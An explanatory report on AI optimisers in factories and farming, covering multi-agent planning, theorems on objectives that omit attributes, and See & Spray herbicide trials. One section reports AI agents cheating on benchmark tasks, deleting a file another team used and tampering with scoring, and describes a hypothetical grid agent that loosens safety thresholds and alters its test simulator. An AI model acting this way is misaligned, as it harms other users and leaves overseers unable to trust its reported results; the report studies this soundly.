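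Manufacturers can measure missed defects directly. Nvidia reports that an inspection system built for Cooler Master, a maker of computer parts, detects 99.6 per cent of defects and lets through 78 per cent fewer than before. Comparable figures from Erlangen would be a better measure of its inspection quality than the number of false calls.

### General Motors at Saginaw

In the 1980s, General Motors' chairman, Roger Smith, spent tens of billions of dollars on modernising the company. GM built a showcase "factory of the future" in Saginaw, Michigan, which was meant to make axles almost automatically, with very few workers. The plant never worked as planned, and GM closed it after a few years.

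Robots of that period repeated programmed movements and worked poorly when a part was slightly out of place. Machines from different makers often could not exchange data, so GM was developing a common communication standard while it built the factories that would depend on it. Engineers had to find many of the faults on the real equipment.

A digital twin addresses this last problem. Levi describes how BMW used one to test the layout, robots and logistics of its new factory in Debrecen, Hungary, before production began. Unlike GM, Siemens wants its factory to handle three to five changes to production a week without disruption. The robots of the 1980s were best at repeating the same task. Siemens is also adding software to a factory that already works, so its planners can go back to the old method if the agent's schedules are poor.

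A before-and-after comparison at Erlangen could credit the planning agent with gains that came from reorganisation alone, just as a comparison in a cooling plant could credit AI with gains from a tune-up. In 1984 GM reopened a closed car factory in Fremont, California, as a joint venture with Toyota. The venture reorganised the work but installed much less new machinery than GM was buying elsewhere. *The Machine That Changed the World* (1990) reported that assembling a car took 19 hours at Fremont, against 31 at GM's conventional plant in Framingham, Massachusetts, with about a third as many defects.

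### Agents with separate targets

Nvidia's Factory Operations Blueprint, a design for factory software announced in 2026, uses a manager agent to direct specialist agents for tasks such as quality control, moving materials and worker safety. Siemens lists the blueprint among the technologies behind its planning work. Foxconn, the world's largest electronics manufacturer, is using it to connect hundreds of specialised agents. Nvidia does not explain how the manager agent should weigh one specialist's target against another's.

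An invented example shows why this matters. Three agents plan an eight-hour shift on a line that makes circuit boards:

- The throughput agent sets the line's speed, and its target is the number of boards built. It chooses the fastest setting, 120 an hour, which gives 960 boards.
- The quality agent sets how strict the cameras are, and its target is to let as few faulty boards through as possible. It chooses the strictest setting, which flags a quarter of the boards, or 240. Nearly all of these are good.
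- The cost agent decides how many people check the flagged boards by hand, and its target is the wage bill. It chooses one person, who can check 80 in a shift and costs €300.

The materials for a board cost €30, and the factory sells it for €50 once it has passed inspection. Leaving aside the few boards that are really faulty, the agents' schedule compares with a better one as follows:

| | Agents' schedule | Better schedule |
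|---|---|---|
| Boards built | 960 | 960 |
| Boards flagged | 240 | 240 |
| People checking | 1 | 3 |
| Flagged boards checked | 80 | 240 |
| Boards shipped | 800 | 960 |
| Wages for checking | €300 | €900 |
| Income after materials and wages | €10,900 | €18,300 |

The cost agent saves €600 in wages, but the factory loses €8,000 in sales. The 160 unchecked boards are still there the next morning, and the next shift adds another 160, so one person checking them never catches up. Every agent still meets its own target. The throughput agent, for example, counts boards as they leave the line, so the growing pile does not affect its score.

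Adding a manager agent does not necessarily solve this. The two schedules tie on throughput and quality, so a manager that averages the three scores would choose the worse schedule because its wage bill is lower. A better rule would score each schedule on the boards shipped and the money left over, and treat the strict camera setting as a constraint.

The planning method at Erlangen offers some protection, because a digital twin of the whole factory can follow boards through to dispatch and show the pile of boards before it forms. This works only if the twin includes the people who check boards by hand and the planner's screen shows the number of boards shipped. The planner also chooses among scenarios the agent has generated, and so can easily miss a good schedule that the agent never proposed. Siemens and Nvidia eventually want to reduce the human role further. Siemens' *Bringing AI to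 the physical world* lists digital twins that optimise "without human intervention" among the innovations the two companies are working towards.

Some conflicts would not appear in a simulation of an ordinary week. Pegatron, another electronics manufacturer, is using Nvidia's blueprint to make better use of its robots so that it no longer needs expensive standby equipment, and estimates a 15 per cent reduction in the cost of such spares. If the simulation includes no breakdowns, removing the spares will look like a pure gain to a planner with a cost target, even though it leaves the factory less able to cope when a main machine breaks down.

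### From one factory to a whole industry

A percentage saving on one task is smaller as a share of the whole factory's costs. If preparing new boards accounts for 2 per cent of a factory's costs, cutting that work by 85 per cent saves 1.7 per cent of the total. The percentage saved across an industry is smaller still, because only some factories do that kind of work and not all of them will adopt the software.

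The evidence for larger savings varies in strength. The alternating-day trials in the Trane buildings measured results against a proper comparison, whereas Evonik's figure for steam use is self-reported and covers a single process. Many of the newer figures are projections. Foxconn expects its agents to raise labour productivity by 15 per cent and cut machine failures by 10 per cent, and the manufacturer Advantech expects to use 10 per cent less energy by having agents manage heating, cooling and lighting in its own factories.

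According to Rhein-Zeitung, Cedrik Neike, the Siemens board member responsible for factory automation, claims more broadly that AI could raise the share of a factory that companies can automate from 30 or 40 per cent to 70 or 80 per cent. These figures describe how much work machines could do, not how much companies would save, because a company can automate a task without making it cheaper.

The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) gives the best-known estimate for industry as a whole. It calculates that widespread use of existing AI applications could save more energy by 2035 than Mexico consumes today. Mexico uses roughly 5 to 8 exajoules a year, depending on whether losses in power stations count, and the world's industry uses about 170. The saving would therefore be about 3 to 5 per cent, well below most of the figures from individual companies.

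Even this is a scenario, and the agency warns that adoption is not currently on course to achieve it. The agency also expects the world's data centres to use about 945 terawatt-hours (3.4 exajoules) of electricity in 2030. Only part of that will run AI, and very little will run factories, but the total is large compared with the possible saving.

Erlangen is a poor guide to these totals because steel, cement and chemicals account for more than half of industry's energy use, and much of that energy goes into heat that the processes require. Better scheduling can keep a cement kiln from standing hot and idle, but the kiln must still reach the temperature at which limestone turns into lime.

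Some of the gains from AI planning may also disappear once every company uses it. A manufacturer that brings a product to market sooner can win customers from slower rivals, but none gains an advantage if they all speed up by the same amount. Buyers would still get new products earlier. Siemens says its agent helps the factory respond to material shortages. A factory that reschedules within minutes of news that a chip is scarce may secure the remaining stock, but if every factory does so, the stock runs out sooner and the total supply of chips stays the same.

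## What a theorem shows about objectives that leave something out

The greenhouse's objective left out humidity, and the reward in the Trane buildings left out water. Such omissions can be harmless, but *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) identifies the conditions under which they eventually leave people worse off than before the optimiser started.

### More attributes than the proxy can mention

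In the model, a state of the world s is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute that a person values. On a farm these might be output, quality and the condition of the soil. The person's true utility, U(s), rises whenever any attribute rises. Limited resources impose the constraint C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute. Once all the resources are in use, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute i also has a minimum, b_i.

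The person has to act through an optimiser but can describe only J of the L attributes to it, where J is smaller than L. The optimiser therefore maximises a proxy utility that depends only on those J attributes. It changes the world step by step, always staying within the available resources, until the proxy is as high as it can go. The model doesn't specify a search method, so the results hold for any algorithm that reaches this maximum.

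Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a website that recommends posts. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard to measure, so the proxy counts only revenue and engagement. As the optimiser works, true utility rises, levels off and then drops below its starting value. The same happens when the proxy is any other pair of the four attributes.

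Their first theorem describes where the optimiser ends up. If the world settles into a final state s*, then

s*_k = b_k for every unmentioned attribute k

so everything the proxy leaves out falls to its minimum. To see why, suppose the farm's soil were still above its minimum in the final state. The optimiser could let the soil decline slightly and spend the freed resources on output. The proxy counts output but not soil, so its score would rise, and the supposed final state could not have been the best one. The argument does not depend on any error in the optimiser's model of the farm.

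Theorem 1 does not prove that anyone is harmed, because a farmer might choose to let an attribute fall to its minimum if the extra output were valuable enough.

### A farm with three attributes

An invented farm shows when the loss outweighs the gain. Let x be output, y quality and z soil, with

U = ln x + ln y + ln z, x + y + z ≤ 12, and each at least 0.1

The logarithms make each extra unit worth less than the one before. The proxy is ln x + ln y.

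| Output, quality, soil | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 4 (start) | 2.20 | 3.58 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 2.77 | 4.16 |
| 5, 5, 2 | 3.22 | 3.91 |
| 5.5, 5.5, 1 | 3.41 | 3.41 |
| 5.95, 5.95, 0.1 (proxy's optimum) | 3.57 | 1.26 |

The farm starts with two units of resources idle. The optimiser puts them into output and quality, which brings the farm to (4, 4, 4), the best state it can reach. After that, any further gain in output or quality lowers the soil. The proxy score keeps rising and doesn't show that the farm has passed its best state. Once soil falls below about 1.2, the farm is worse off than at the start. At the proxy's optimum, a small increase in soil would improve the farm about 60 times as much as an equal increase in output.

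If the farmer sets a floor of 2 on soil, the optimiser stops at (5, 5, 2), where true utility is 3.91. That is below the best possible 4.16 but better than the start. To set the floor, the farmer has to know that soil matters and be able to measure it, but does not need to know exactly what it is worth compared with output.

### When the loss is certain

Theorem 2 gives two conditions under which optimising any incomplete proxy lowers true utility to a given level u or below. First, for any amount of utility, the feasible states worth at least that amount form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Loosely, changing the world enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one attribute the proxy leaves out has a low enough minimum.

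The farm example illustrates the proof. The starting utility is u = 3.58. Among feasible states with at least that utility, the one with the highest proxy score is about (5.38, 5.38, 1.24). Compactness guarantees that such a state exists. If the minimum for soil is below 1.24, the optimiser can still raise its score from there by trading soil for output. Every state with a higher score has a utility below 3.58, so the farm must end up worse off. A lower minimum makes the loss larger, and at 0.001 the final utility would be −3.32. Since the same argument works for any u, the possible loss has no limit.

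The conclusion depends on how well the counted attributes can make up for the others. If true utility were simply x + y + z, an extra unit of output would fully replace a lost unit of soil. The proxy's optimum would then be worth 12, the same as (4, 4, 4), and the omission would cost nothing. To tell such cases apart, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as

(∂U/∂s_i) ÷ (∂C/∂s_i)

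which is roughly how much utility the person gains by spending a little more of the resources on attribute i. If this falls towards zero as the attribute grows, the first condition holds, given some technical assumptions about U and C. For the farm's output it is 1/x, so each extra unit of output makes up for less of the lost soil.

### How realistic the assumptions are

The model treats resources as fixed, but technology can increase them. With soil at 0.1, the farm's total resources would have to grow from 12 to about 38 to restore the starting utility. Growth can delay or offset the loss of utility, but it doesn't protect the soil, because the optimiser puts the new resources into output and quality.

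The assumption that attributes only compete is more doubtful. In the model, giving up soil quality always frees resources for output, but on a real farm poor soil eventually reduces the harvest. Maintaining the soil would therefore help an optimiser maximise output over twenty years, even if its objective doesn't mention soil. It would help much less over a single season, and the controllers in the Trane buildings planned only 15 minutes ahead.

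The theorems also assume that optimisation continues to the end. Real systems often stop well short, as Google's cooling controller did when its engineers confined it to a narrow operating range. It is hard to know where to stop. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", as happened when managers in planned economies gamed their production targets. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can tell in advance when a measure will break down, so developers of general-purpose AI need a firm limit on optimisation. They add that limited data and computing power stop a trained model from fully satisfying even its stated objective, which creates a second gap between what people want and what they get. Not knowing the breaking point in advance is less worrying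 for a cooling plant, because its operators can discover it late and still go back to the old rules.

Finally, the optimiser in the theorems never changes its objective, whereas in practice engineers revise objectives, as the Trane team did with its constraints. But the model also leaves out costs that fall on other people, because it has only one person, who both values every attribute and sets the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave the problem of combining several people's preferences to later work, although it would arise everywhere in an economy full of optimisers.

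### The paper's remedies

One remedy is to make the optimiser leave unmentioned attributes as they are. On the farm this would hold soil at 4, and the optimiser would stop at (4, 4, 4). If the proxy also values the mentioned attributes correctly, any gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in true utility. But the optimiser has to protect many attributes that nobody has listed for it. Researchers have tried to solve this by penalising changes to the world in general, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain hard to do reliably.

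Another remedy is for the person to give the optimiser a new proxy or switch it off at regular reviews. This is not enough by itself, because an optimiser could destroy a lot of soil for a tiny gain in output before the first review. The only guaranteed way to avoid a loss from such an optimiser is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the optimiser is efficient, meaning that it reduces an attribute the proxy omits only where this helps to raise one the proxy includes, and that it changes the world slowly compared with the time between reviews.

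At each review, the person should then choose the J attributes with the highest sensitivity. At the farm's starting point the sensitivities are 1/3 for output, 1/3 for quality and 1/4 for soil, so the original proxy is the right one. At (4, 4, 4) all three are 1/4, the guarantee of improvement ends, and the farmer should switch the optimiser off. The speed limit could be hard to meet in industry, because software that reschedules a factory within minutes can do a lot of damage if managers review its objective only once a year.

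Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state. At each review, the person names only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the optimiser holds the rest constant. Suppose the farm has already reached (5.95, 5.95, 0.1). The first round trades output for soil, reaching (3.03, 5.95, 3.03) and raising true utility from 1.26 to 4.00. The second trades quality for soil and raises utility to 4.11, and later rounds approach 4.16. The recovery is quick because soil in the model improves as easily as it declines, whereas real soil can take decades to recover and extinct species never do.

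Regular correction also requires the person to know how much every attribute currently matters, including those that were too hard to describe to the optimiser.

### Objectives that mention everything

Sven Neth objected in 2026 that the model covers only proxies that ignore some attributes, when a proxy could count all of them in a simplified way. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, report this criticism and study proxies of that kind. They prove that when resources are bounded, a proxy can include every attribute and still lead to a bad outcome by weighing them wrongly. For any state in which no attribute can rise without another falling, some such proxy ranks that state highest, however little people value it.

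On the farm, if the proxy gives soil a tenth of its proper weight, the optimiser ends at about (5.71, 5.71, 0.57), where true utility is 2.93, still worse than at the start. With a quarter of the proper weight, true utility ends at 3.64, slightly better than at the start. A rough weight for soil can be enough to avoid a loss, though some other weights would be disastrous.

Cross and colleagues also show that an agent can value almost every outcome as people do and still choose a catastrophe. In one example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction, which gives four possible settings. It values three of them exactly as people do, but it gives the highest value to the fourth, in which two trains collide. With 20 switches there are more than a million settings, so an agent could agree with people on 99.9999 per cent of them and still choose the crash. If the possible states form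 a continuous range, no test of average accuracy can rule out every catastrophic proxy.

These results show only that catastrophic proxies exist. The proofs construct them, for example by adding a narrow spike of value at the worst state. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that such a proxy is not particularly natural, and they expect most natural proxies that pass a strict accuracy test to be well aligned. They do not estimate how often training would produce a catastrophic one.

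Some proposed designs optimise less hard. A quantilizer, for example, chooses at random from a top fraction of the options instead of always taking the best. If there are 20 switches and one combination that causes a crash is wrongly rated best, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1 per cent would choose it about once in 10,000 decisions. That is much better than choosing it every time, but it is still too often for a railway.

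### How much a safe objective has to contain

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, instead ask how much information about people's preferences an objective needs before a very capable agent can safely pursue it. The objective in their model rewards only outcomes, and nobody changes it after the start. They prove that

information in bits ≥ (1 ÷ p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

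Here p is the highest chance that a capable agent has of bringing about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. V† is the lowest acceptable value. V̄ is the average value that results when the agent optimises an objective unrelated to what people want, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of that value. D measures how far apart the two quantities are, in bits. Roughly, D grows with the information needed to pick out one safe outcome. The factor 1/p appears because most safe outcomes will be unattainable, so the designer has to specify many alternatives.

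Marklund and colleagues suggest that a single outcome might take terabytes to describe and that the designer might need millions or billions of them. With more moderate numbers, such as V† = 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 = 0.01 and p equal to one in a million, the formula requires at least 2.3 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes, less than a typical phone photo. The prohibitive figures therefore come from the estimates that go into the theorem. The basic version also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other, although a greenhouse at 19.1 °C is clearly about as good as one at 19.0 °C. A second version allows similar outcomes to share a value, but they argue that the requirement would still be too large.

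The main example is an imagined coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. A cooling controller with 12 settings could not do this because it has no access to the software that measures its performance.

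In this model the danger comes from competence, since an agent that acts at random is unlikely to get a change to the grid's code accepted. Marklund and colleagues also prove that a limited agent can be useful. Even with very little information about people's preferences, some combination of proxy and level of optimisation does better than simple, uninformed behaviour. The theorem does not show how to find that level. The researchers recommend that agents keep learning what people want while working, a case their main theorem does not cover.

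### AI agents that exploit the letter of a task

Current AI agents sometimes meet a target in ways that defeat its purpose. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Across 20 models, the share of runs with cheating ranged from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs.

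In one scenario that closely resembles the farm, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared, and it deleted a large file that another team was still using. The test also counts agents that tamper with the scoring. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model doesn't cover such tampering, because its proxy always measures the mentioned attributes correctly.

The scenarios give agents opportunities to cheat, so the percentages do not show how often an agent would cheat in a factory. Gray Swan still recommends aiming for a rate very close to zero because agents meet such opportunities many times a day, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. An agent that cheated at 0.8 per cent of a thousand opportunities would cheat eight times.

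Telling an agent not to cheat does not always work. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from a research institute that warns about advanced AI, notes that agents sometimes break such instructions even while citing them in their reasoning. Closing the loopholes is more effective. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found that simple changes to the test environment cut the rate of cheating by 88 per cent, from about 6.5 to 0.8 per cent of runs, without reducing the agents' success at their tasks. But models that almost never cheated on standard tasks did so more often on harder versions. A plant that tests its agents only on routine work could therefore miss what they do during a shortage or a breakdown, when there may be no honest way to meet the target.

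## Farming guided by sensors and models

Damage from a poor decision on a farm can take years to appear, because weeds drop seed that sprouts in later seasons and soil changes slowly, whereas a poor setting in a cooling plant shows up on the meters within hours. One measured example of this delayed damage comes from John Deere's See & Spray, a machine that decides which patches of a field need weedkiller. Algorithms have more control in the Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge, a competition in the Netherlands where they manage an entire crop.

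### A sprayer that recognises weeds

Farmers have traditionally broadcast herbicide, which means spraying the whole field. Weeds usually grow in patches, so much of the spray lands on bare soil or on the crop. Deere's See & Spray, launched in 2021, opens its nozzles only over weeds.

The machine carries 36 cameras a metre apart on a boom 120 feet (37 metres) wide, according to Vision Systems Design's *John Deere Uses Machine Vision and Machine Learning to Automate Agriculture*. A neural network marks the crop and the weeds in each image, pixel by pixel. The software then locates each weed in the field and sprays it, all within milliseconds, according to The Robot Report's *AI for agriculture*. It has to be this fast because the boom passes over more than 2,500 square feet a second at 15 miles an hour. Agronomists and weed scientists advised on labelling the training images, Meta AI reports.

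Weeds are easiest to detect on bare ground, where anything green is a weed. In a growing crop, the network has to tell weeds from crop plants. The second generation does this in more crops, including wheat, barley and sugar beet, and can also adjust the dose of fungicide or nutrients based on how thickly the crop is growing. AgriNews' *Deere highlights updated sprayer technology* (2026) notes that the farmer chooses whether to give more nutrients to the thickest growth or to the thin patches to help them catch up.

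### How much herbicide it saves

John Deere (2025) announced that customers used See & Spray on more than five million acres (two million hectares) in 2025, cutting their use of non-residual herbicide by almost 50 per cent and saving nearly 31 million gallons of spray mix. The year before, John Deere's *See & Spray™ Customers See 59% Average Herbicide Savings in 2024* (2024) reported a larger percentage saving on just over one million acres. By 2026 the area had reached about 12 million acres, with average savings above 50 per cent, according to MarketBeat's *Deere & Company Q4 Earnings Call Highlights*.

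Spray mix is mostly water, so a figure in gallons makes the amount of herbicide seem larger than it is. *Weed Population Impacts Using Targeted Herbicide Applications with See & Spray™* (Avent, Norsworthy and colleagues, 2025) reports an Arkansas trial in which 140 litres of mix carried about 3.4 kg of active ingredients. The 50 per cent figure also leaves out residual herbicides, which stay in the soil and stop weeds from sprouting. In the Arkansas trial, herbicides sprayed over the whole field at planting cost $77 per hectare, out of a total herbicide bill of $262. Even halving the cost of everything after that would cut the bill by only about 35 per cent.

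University trials of precision spraying have found herbicide savings ranging from almost nothing to 91 per cent. Iowa State University Extension's *Precision Spraying Technology* (2024) reports savings of 44 to 91 per cent across five soybean fields, and 76 per cent overall, with the lowest savings in the field with the most weeds. An earlier Arkansas trial, reported in *Comparing herbicide application methods with See & Spray™ technology in soybean* (Avent, Norsworthy and colleagues, 2024), found savings of 28 to 62 per cent at a medium setting.

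In Nebraska, See & Spray killed weeds about as well as broadcast spraying but saved no more than 5 per cent of the herbicide. Leise, Singh and colleagues, who reported the result in *Targeted weed management with precision sprayers in corn and soybean* (2025), had used no residual herbicide that year, so weeds were growing nearly everywhere. A year earlier, after a residual treatment, a rival company's sprayer had saved them 87 to 94 per cent. The crop and the machine were different too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weeds, but the results from the Iowa fields, where a single machine was used, also suggest that savings are smaller when weeds are more widespread.

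A large saving therefore depends partly on a good conventional spray earlier in the season. Some of the benefit doesn't need AI. The Weed Science Society of America's *Smart Sprayer Study Confirms AI's Cost-Cutting Capabilities* (2026), which reports on a study of a rival sprayer, notes that growers would gain from some of the tested herbicide programmes even with ordinary equipment.

### What the cheapest setting costs later

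At its lowest sensitivity setting, See & Spray ignores small weeds, which saves herbicide. Avent and colleagues compared the lowest and highest settings with broadcast spraying on the same soybean plots from 2022 to 2024. The main weed was Palmer amaranth, a fast-growing pigweed that produces a great many seeds.

| | Broadcast | Highest sensitivity | Lowest sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of sprays after planting, per hectare | $227 | $141 | $119 |
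| Soybean yield, per hectare | 4,220 kg | 4,350 kg | 4,480 kg |
| Palmer amaranth left at harvest, per hectare | 268 | 343 | 1,380 |
| Rise in seedlings sprouting from soil samples over the trial, per m² | 783 | 1,077 | 2,246 |

A farmer who looked only at cost and yield would choose the lowest setting, but on those plots weeds at spraying time rose from 867 per hectare in the first year to 2,870 in the second and 11,300 in the third. The other two treatments showed no significant increase. A single year's accounts leave out future weed control, which declined as one would expect from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem.

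The trial covered one site, and some seed may have blown between plots. Deere's subsidiary Blue River Technology, which designed the sprayer's vision system, helped pay for the research. This funding is a reason for caution about the savings but makes the unfavourable result for the lowest setting more believable.

Neighbours may bear some of the cost. Palmer amaranth can spread more than five metres in a year, and a larger population has more chances to evolve herbicide resistance. One population in Arkansas already resists seven types of herbicide. *Precision agriculture research measures effectiveness of See & Spray technology* (Lovett, 2025) reports estimated statewide savings of $1.6 million to $48 million a year if farmers use the machine properly, and costs of more than $60 million a year if they use it badly.

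Deere's pricing does little to discourage the lowest setting. The standard fee in a growing crop is $5 for each acre the machine leaves unsprayed, so Deere earns more when the machine sprays less. The farmer still chooses the sensitivity, and since the 2026 season Deere has also offered an annual licence for unlimited use, under which its revenue doesn't depend on how much the machine sprays. Farmers can avoid the problem by using the highest setting, which cost only $22 more per hectare than the lowest and was still $86 cheaper than broadcast spraying.

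### Algorithms in charge of a greenhouse

Wageningen University & Research runs the Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge in its greenhouses at Bleiswijk. Teams write software that decides how to heat, light, ventilate and water a crop. The team with the highest net profit, which is the value of the harvest minus the cost of growing it, wins. A heavy crop therefore doesn't help a team if growing it used too much energy.

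In the first Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge, in 2018, five teams each controlled a 96-square-metre compartment of cucumbers remotely for four months, while growers ran another by hand. *Remote Control of Greenhouse Vegetable Production with Artificial Intelligence* (Hemming, de Zwart and colleagues, 2019) reports that one of the five algorithms outperformed the growers. Luck could have decided the ranking, because each team and the growers had only one compartment. However, *Team Koala wins Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge* (New Ag International, 2022) reports that the winning team's captain, Kenneth Tran, won again in 2022 with lettuce, which suggests that his methods mattered.

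Five teams grew dwarf tomatoes without human intervention in the fourth and latest Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge, held in 2024–2025, according to Informa Connect's *Teams Tackle Autonomous Dwarf Tomato Cultivation in Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge*. Team IDEAS won with what HortiDaily's *All-or-nothing strategy pays off in Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge* calls an all-or-nothing strategy. It harvested the equivalent of 45 kg of tomatoes per square metre from plants that did not look very pretty after three months. Its win over four other algorithms doesn't show how an expert grower would have done with the same crop. The organisers' overview, Wageningen University & Research's *Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge*, concludes more generally that software can now manage a complete tomato crop.

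Ugly plants matter little in a greenhouse, because growers clear them out at the end of the season and start again. Profit over one crop is therefore a reasonable proxy for success in a greenhouse, but a worse one in an open field, where the weeds and soil remain for the next crop.

### Risks beyond the single farm

*Artificial intelligence, systemic risks, and sustainability* (Galaz, Centeno and colleagues, 2021) focuses on the systemic risks of AI's spread through farming, forestry and fishing. These are risks that spread through the connections between people, machines and ecosystems. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Agriculture Requires Systemic Understanding of Risks and Externalities* (Tzachor, Devare and colleagues, 2022) raises similar concerns. It adds that models tuned for yield may have unintended social and ecological effects, and that safety and security problems grow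 when farms rely on machine-learning platforms at scale. Both papers are mainly arguments, and the evidence varies a good deal from one risk to the next.

Biased data is one concern, because a model trained on large, well-measured farms may give poor advice to a small farm with different soil and crops. Galaz and colleagues support this mostly by reasoning. Their clearest field evidence is about people misusing good tools. Many farmers have used precision equipment to apply more nitrogen fertiliser, in the hope of higher yields, when it could have helped them apply less.

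The evidence for unequal access is stronger. Early studies cited by Galaz and colleagues found the largest economic gains on big farms, which can spread fixed costs over more land. In Lovett's figures for See & Spray, an upgrade costing $25,000 pays for itself after covering 819 acres, and one costing $75,000 after 2,460. A farm with 2,000 acres of soybeans would recover either cost within two seasons, while a farm with 100 acres would need about eight seasons for the cheaper upgrade and 25 for the more expensive one.

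Targeted sprayers also save less in smaller fields. Weeds are densest along the edges, and a ten-metre strip around the edge of a square field takes up 16 per cent of 15 acres but only 5 per cent of 150. *Targeted-Spray Technology Tradeoffs and Patterns* (Temple, July 2026) describes data from about 75 Pennsylvania fields that confirm the smaller savings. Another worry is that equipment makers will use farmers' data to lock them into contracts or charge different farmers different prices, but so far this rests only on reasoning about incentives.

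The third risk is that farms gain efficiency by giving up resilience. Landscapes that produce high yields of a few crops have lost much of their wildlife, including pollinators and the natural enemies of pests, so a drought or a new pest does more harm. The evidence for this is strong, but it concerns industrial farming in general. Galaz and colleagues expect AI to speed up the trend because AI favours large, uniform fields, but they accept that this will be hard to prove because many other forces also change land use. The weeds in Arkansas are a measured case of the same trade-off at the scale of a single field.

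Accidents and attacks could also spread through shared networks. In June 2021 a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock computers until the owner pays, forced many American meat plants to close. The attack did not involve farm AI, but it showed that one attack can stop food production at many sites. Security rules for connected equipment address part of this danger. Galaz and colleagues argue that accidental failures could also cascade from farm to farm, but they rely on the theory of "normal accidents", which holds that very complex systems fail in ways nobody planned for, and give no example from farming.

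Four years later, Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) share most of these concerns in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* and put more weight on who controls the technology. They trace the risks to concentrated power, weak regulation, commercial pressure and systems that outsiders cannot inspect. They also warn of rebound effects, in which savings encourage more use. For example, if targeted spraying halves the herbicide used in each pass, a farmer who then sprays twice as often uses as much as before. They present their case studies as illustrations, drawing on six interviews, only two of them about farming. The explanation of how harm could spread has become fuller since 2021, but there is still little evidence of how often it happens.

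### When every farm takes the same advice

Shared advice can raise both the average harvest and the risk of a very bad year. In a hypothetical district, 100 farms grow ten varieties of wheat, with ten farms to each. In a normal year the varieties average 8 tonnes per hectare. Every year each variety has a 10 per cent chance of catching a disease that cuts its yield to 2 tonnes, and the diseases strike independently. A popular app then identifies the best variety, which yields 9 tonnes, and every farm switches to it.

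| | Ten varieties | Best variety only | Four best varieties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal yield, tonnes per hectare | 8.0 | 9.0 | 8.85 |
| Chance that a given farm's crop fails | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Long-run average yield | 7.4 | 8.3 | 8.2 |
| Chance that the district loses over half its harvest in a year | Under 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | About 1 in 270 |

Each farmer using the app harvests 12 per cent more on average and faces the same risk of a failed crop as before. But the failures now happen at the same time, so in a bad year neighbours have no grain to sell to one another and the local mill has nothing to grind. A trial on one farm would show the larger harvest but not that farms now fail together.

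The general formula for the year-to-year variance of the average harvest across n equally risky farms is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

where σ² is the variance of one farm's harvest and ρ is the correlation between any two farms, from 0 if their harvests are unrelated to 1 if they always rise and fall together. With 100 unrelated farms, the district's harvest swings only a tenth as much as a single farm's (the square root of 1/100). With a correlation of 0.5 it swings 71 per cent as much, and adding more farms hardly helps.

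Neighbouring farms share the same weather, so they are never fully independent, and the first column exaggerates how safe the old district was. Uniform planting is still dangerous. In 1970 most American hybrid maize carried the same inherited weakness, and a new strain of leaf blight destroyed about 15 per cent of the national crop. Seed companies had spread that weakness without any AI. An advice model could spread a similar weakness faster, though this is still a prediction.

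When many farms use the same software, one fault can affect all of them. If an update to a weed classifier made it overlook one species, that species would survive and set seed on every farm that installed the update. But the maker could send a correction to all of those farms once somebody noticed the fault.

A possible compromise, shown in the last column of the table, is to spread the farms over the four best varieties. This lowers the average yield by less than 2 per cent and makes a disastrous year far less likely. But a farmer who accepts the fourth-best variety gives up some income mainly for the benefit of other farmers. An app that maximises each user's yield would never recommend this, so a cooperative, an insurer or a government would have to ask for the varieties to be spread out or pay for it.

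### A forecast that causes a shortage

Shared predictions can also do harm after planting. Suppose a country's mills use 100,000 tonnes of wheat a week and all subscribe to the same harvest forecast. In June it predicts a crop 4 per cent below normal. The shortfall over the year would be about 208,000 tonnes, or two weeks' supply, which imports could easily cover.

Each mill sensibly decides to buy three extra weeks of grain before the price goes up. Together they try to buy 700,000 tonnes in a month when they would normally buy 400,000. The price jumps, and bakers who can't afford to stock up run short. This happens before the harvest, so it happens even if the forecast is wrong. And if the model treats high prices as a sign of scarcity, its next forecast will predict even greater scarcity.

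With ten independent forecasts, some mills would have expected a normal crop and waited. But an early warning that everyone trusts gives importers time to order grain, so keeping forecasts secret could make a real shortage worse. Hoarding on this scale also happens without AI. In 2007 and 2008 the world price of rice roughly tripled despite good harvests, largely because governments restricted exports and importers rushed to buy. An AI forecast might start a similar rush, but no case has been documented.

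### Cleaner fields and smaller farms

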